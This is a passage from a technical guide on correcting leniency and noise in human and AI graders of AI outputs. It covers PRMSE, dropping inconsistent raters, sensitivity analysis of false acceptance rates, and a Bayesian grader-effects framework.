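A rank correlation may be low because the reference marks are noisy. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a generous AI grader matched the human ranking much better on one task than on a second, where its scores bunched near the top. But the human raters also agreed with each other less on the second task (a weighted kappa of 0.12, against 0.28 on the first), so noise in their marks may explain part of the difference.

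Educational testers use a measure called proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) to allow for such noise. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, treat each human mark as a true score T plus random noise, and define

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against T) / (variance of T)

A PRMSE of 1 means the scores match the true scores perfectly, 0 means they are no better than giving every output the average score, and a negative value means they are worse than that. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite AI graders with a PRMSE of −0.62 in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*.

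Nobody can observe T, but two independent marks per output are enough to estimate how much noise there is. Half the average squared difference between the two marks estimates the noise variance V of a single mark. The average of the two has a noise variance of V/2, so one subtracts V/2 from both

- the average squared distance between the rater's scores and the panel's averages, and
- the variance of the panel's averages.

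The first result estimates the mean squared error against T, and the second estimates the variance of T. Suppose two panels, one careful and one noisy, mark the same outputs:

| | Careful panel | Noisy panel |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance of one mark (V) | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of panel averages | 4.5 | 6 |
| Squared distance before correction | 2.5 | 4 |
| Squared distance after correction | 1.5 | 3 |
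| Apparent reduction in error, before → after | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| PRMSE, before → after | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.75 |

With the careful panel, the PRMSE before correction is 1 − (2.5 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.50. The "apparent" figures don't subtract the raters' error variance, so the same scores look worse when the panel is noisier. Loukina and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where the apparent figure for one scoring system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the human raters, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80.

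PRMSE is most useful for comparing corrections tested on different reference sets. As Loukina and colleagues point out, it doesn't change which of two sets of scores looks better against the same marks. They recommend at least 1,000 outputs with two marks each, or perhaps 500 if the marks correlate above 0.65, but few developers will have that many.

PRMSE also has two limitations. It assumes that the panel's errors average out to zero, so it can't detect leniency that the panelists share. And it combines leniency and discernment in a single number. For the five outputs above, with no noise in the marks, PRMSE would rise from 0.12 to 0.30 even though the ranking got worse.

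Noise in the human marks can also make a rater seem to squeeze the scale, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But some essays with very low marks got them partly by chance, so part of this pattern would appear even if the judges didn't squeeze the scale. The study checked this on English essays with two human marks each, sorting the essays by one mark and comparing the judges' scores with the other. The squeeze clearly remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on another. A developer should run this check before stretching a rater's scores to undo a squeeze.

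### Dropping raters

A developer can leave out biased or inconsistent raters instead of correcting their ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters from each half and took a majority vote.

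The effect of filtering looks smaller in the details than in the headline figures. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, using only consistent raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only inconsistent raters changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these (28 of 150), but the filter accounts for only the 17, or about 11%. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline requests, whose verdicts flip easily.

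### Error or a minority view

The consistent raters judged the requests more harmful, so the filter made the verdicts stricter. Whether it also made them more accurate depends on how consistency was measured. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. But requests on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who rates a question about helping a friend who self-harms as harmless and a request for methods as very harmful looks less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm as dangerous. The filter may therefore have removed some of the more discerning raters.

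Other evidence in the same paper points more clearly to error. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In another dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably didn't remove one social group. The people it removed could still share a more permissive view of harm.

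Several kinds of evidence would help tell error from a minority view:

- **Repeated items.** A real view should be stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and 20 other items in between. They caution that someone can also misread the question consistently.
- **An outside mark.** Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and these levels correlated at 0.59 with people's average ratings. If the dropped raters followed the levels as closely as the others did, the filter probably removed a different standard rather than error. The levels are only a rough check, since they reflect the language model's own idea of harm.
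- **Agreement among dissenters.** Careless raters have little reason to dissent on the same items, while people with a shared view do. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that linking polarized ratings to groups of annotators typically takes no more than 20 annotators. Shared dissent can also come from a shared mistake, so the developer should ask for reasons too.

When the evidence suggests that a minority view is real, a developer can keep it and still reduce noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a model that estimates annotators' competence without treating every disagreement as an error.

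Dropping many raters is risky even when some are known to be careless. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers (15% and 19% of raters). Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so a filter for inconsistency would keep them.

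It seems best to drop only the few raters who contradict themselves on repeated items or fail clear-cut reference items, and to report results with and without them. Dropping the same number of raters at random shows how many verdicts change just from having fewer raters. If all raters are equally lenient, dropping some of them won't correct the leniency.

### Reporting an uncertain bias

Even a well-tested correction depends on an estimate of the bias, and a single corrected figure does not show how uncertain that estimate is. A report is more informative if it gives the conclusion across the plausible range of bias and states what size of bias would reverse it.

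Suppose a developer wants to know whether more than half of the outputs in the running example are good. The pass rate is 73% and the sensitivity is 0.95. The Rogan-Gladen estimate then depends on the false acceptance rate:

| False acceptance rate | Estimated share of good outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 66% |
| 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 51% |
| 0.51 | 50% |
| 0.54 | 46% |

With 100 bad reference items, the rater plausibly passes between 30% and 50% of bad outputs. The developer could report that 51% to 66% of the outputs are good, and that more than half are good unless the rater passes more than 51% of bad outputs. With 50 bad items, the upper end of the plausible range rises to 54%, and the developer could no longer conclude that more than half are good. A full analysis would also vary the sensitivity and the overall pass rate.

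The same approach works for comparing models. Suppose a second model has a pass rate of 78%. If the false acceptance rate is 40% for both models, the second leads by 9 points after correction. That lead disappears if the rater passes 52.5% of the second model's bad outputs but only 40% of the first's. Fiedler's biology comparison showed that a difference of that size in false acceptance rates is plausible.

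### Separating the grader from the output

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework for checking graders and comparing models in the same analysis. It treats each score as a sign of the output's position on a hidden scale:

position = overall average + grader effect + model effect + question effect + grader-by-model effect

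Like the many-facet Rasch model, the framework estimates a separate threshold for each step on the scale.

The last term matters most for choosing a correction because it shows whether a grader favors one model, and subtracting the grader effect alone would not fix that. A similar term can show whether a grader is lenient on particular questions. When graders choose between two answers, another term can show how much each grader favors longer answers.

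The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every effect. It pulls the estimates for graders with few scores towards their group's average, much like the shrinkage described earlier. Dubois and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter. A common choice is any effect between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of a pass to 54.5% at most.

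The framework can also show why graders disagree. In one example, agreement between graders was worse than chance. Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated leniency, simulated new scores and recalculated agreement. Agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from constant differences in generosity, which a severity adjustment can fix. If agreement had stayed low, the graders would have been judging the outputs differently, and the adjustment would not have helped.

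All of these examples use simulated data and are mainly about AI graders, with human scores serving as a form of ground truth. As with the Rasch model, measuring leniency that the human graders share would require adding reference marks.

### Comparing the corrections

The signs of failure below assume that the developer has held back some reference items for testing.

| Correction | Data it needs | What it repairs | Signal it can destroy | Sign of failure |
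|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater training | Practice outputs with reference marks and reasons | Misunderstood standards | Real similarities and differences, if raters spread or lower scores to look strict | Scores fall but rank correlation doesn't rise |
| Reference examples | Sound examples from the whole quality range, kept up to date | Unclear or shifting use of the scale | Gaps between outputs, if scores drift towards an example; qualities the rubric omits | Scores cluster near an example, or specific checks conflict with overall judgments |
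| Severity adjustment | Many scores per rater, with shared or randomly assigned outputs | Constant differences between raters | Real differences between the batches that raters received | Rank correlation falls, or shuffled adjustments change the ranking just as much |
| Average correction | Reference marks for a random sample, or error rates that still hold | The overall pass rate | None in single verdicts, but it can reverse a comparison if leniency differs by model | Impossible rates, very wide intervals, or a different winner with separate error rates |
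| Reward correction | Preference data, plus labels for the unwanted feature and for correctness | Excess reward for agreement, length or style | Credit for deserved agreement or useful detail | The model contradicts users who are right, or loses useful detail |
| Dropping raters | Repeated items and clear-cut reference items for each rater | Careless ratings | Minority views and discerning judgments | The dropped raters match the reference marks as well as the others do |
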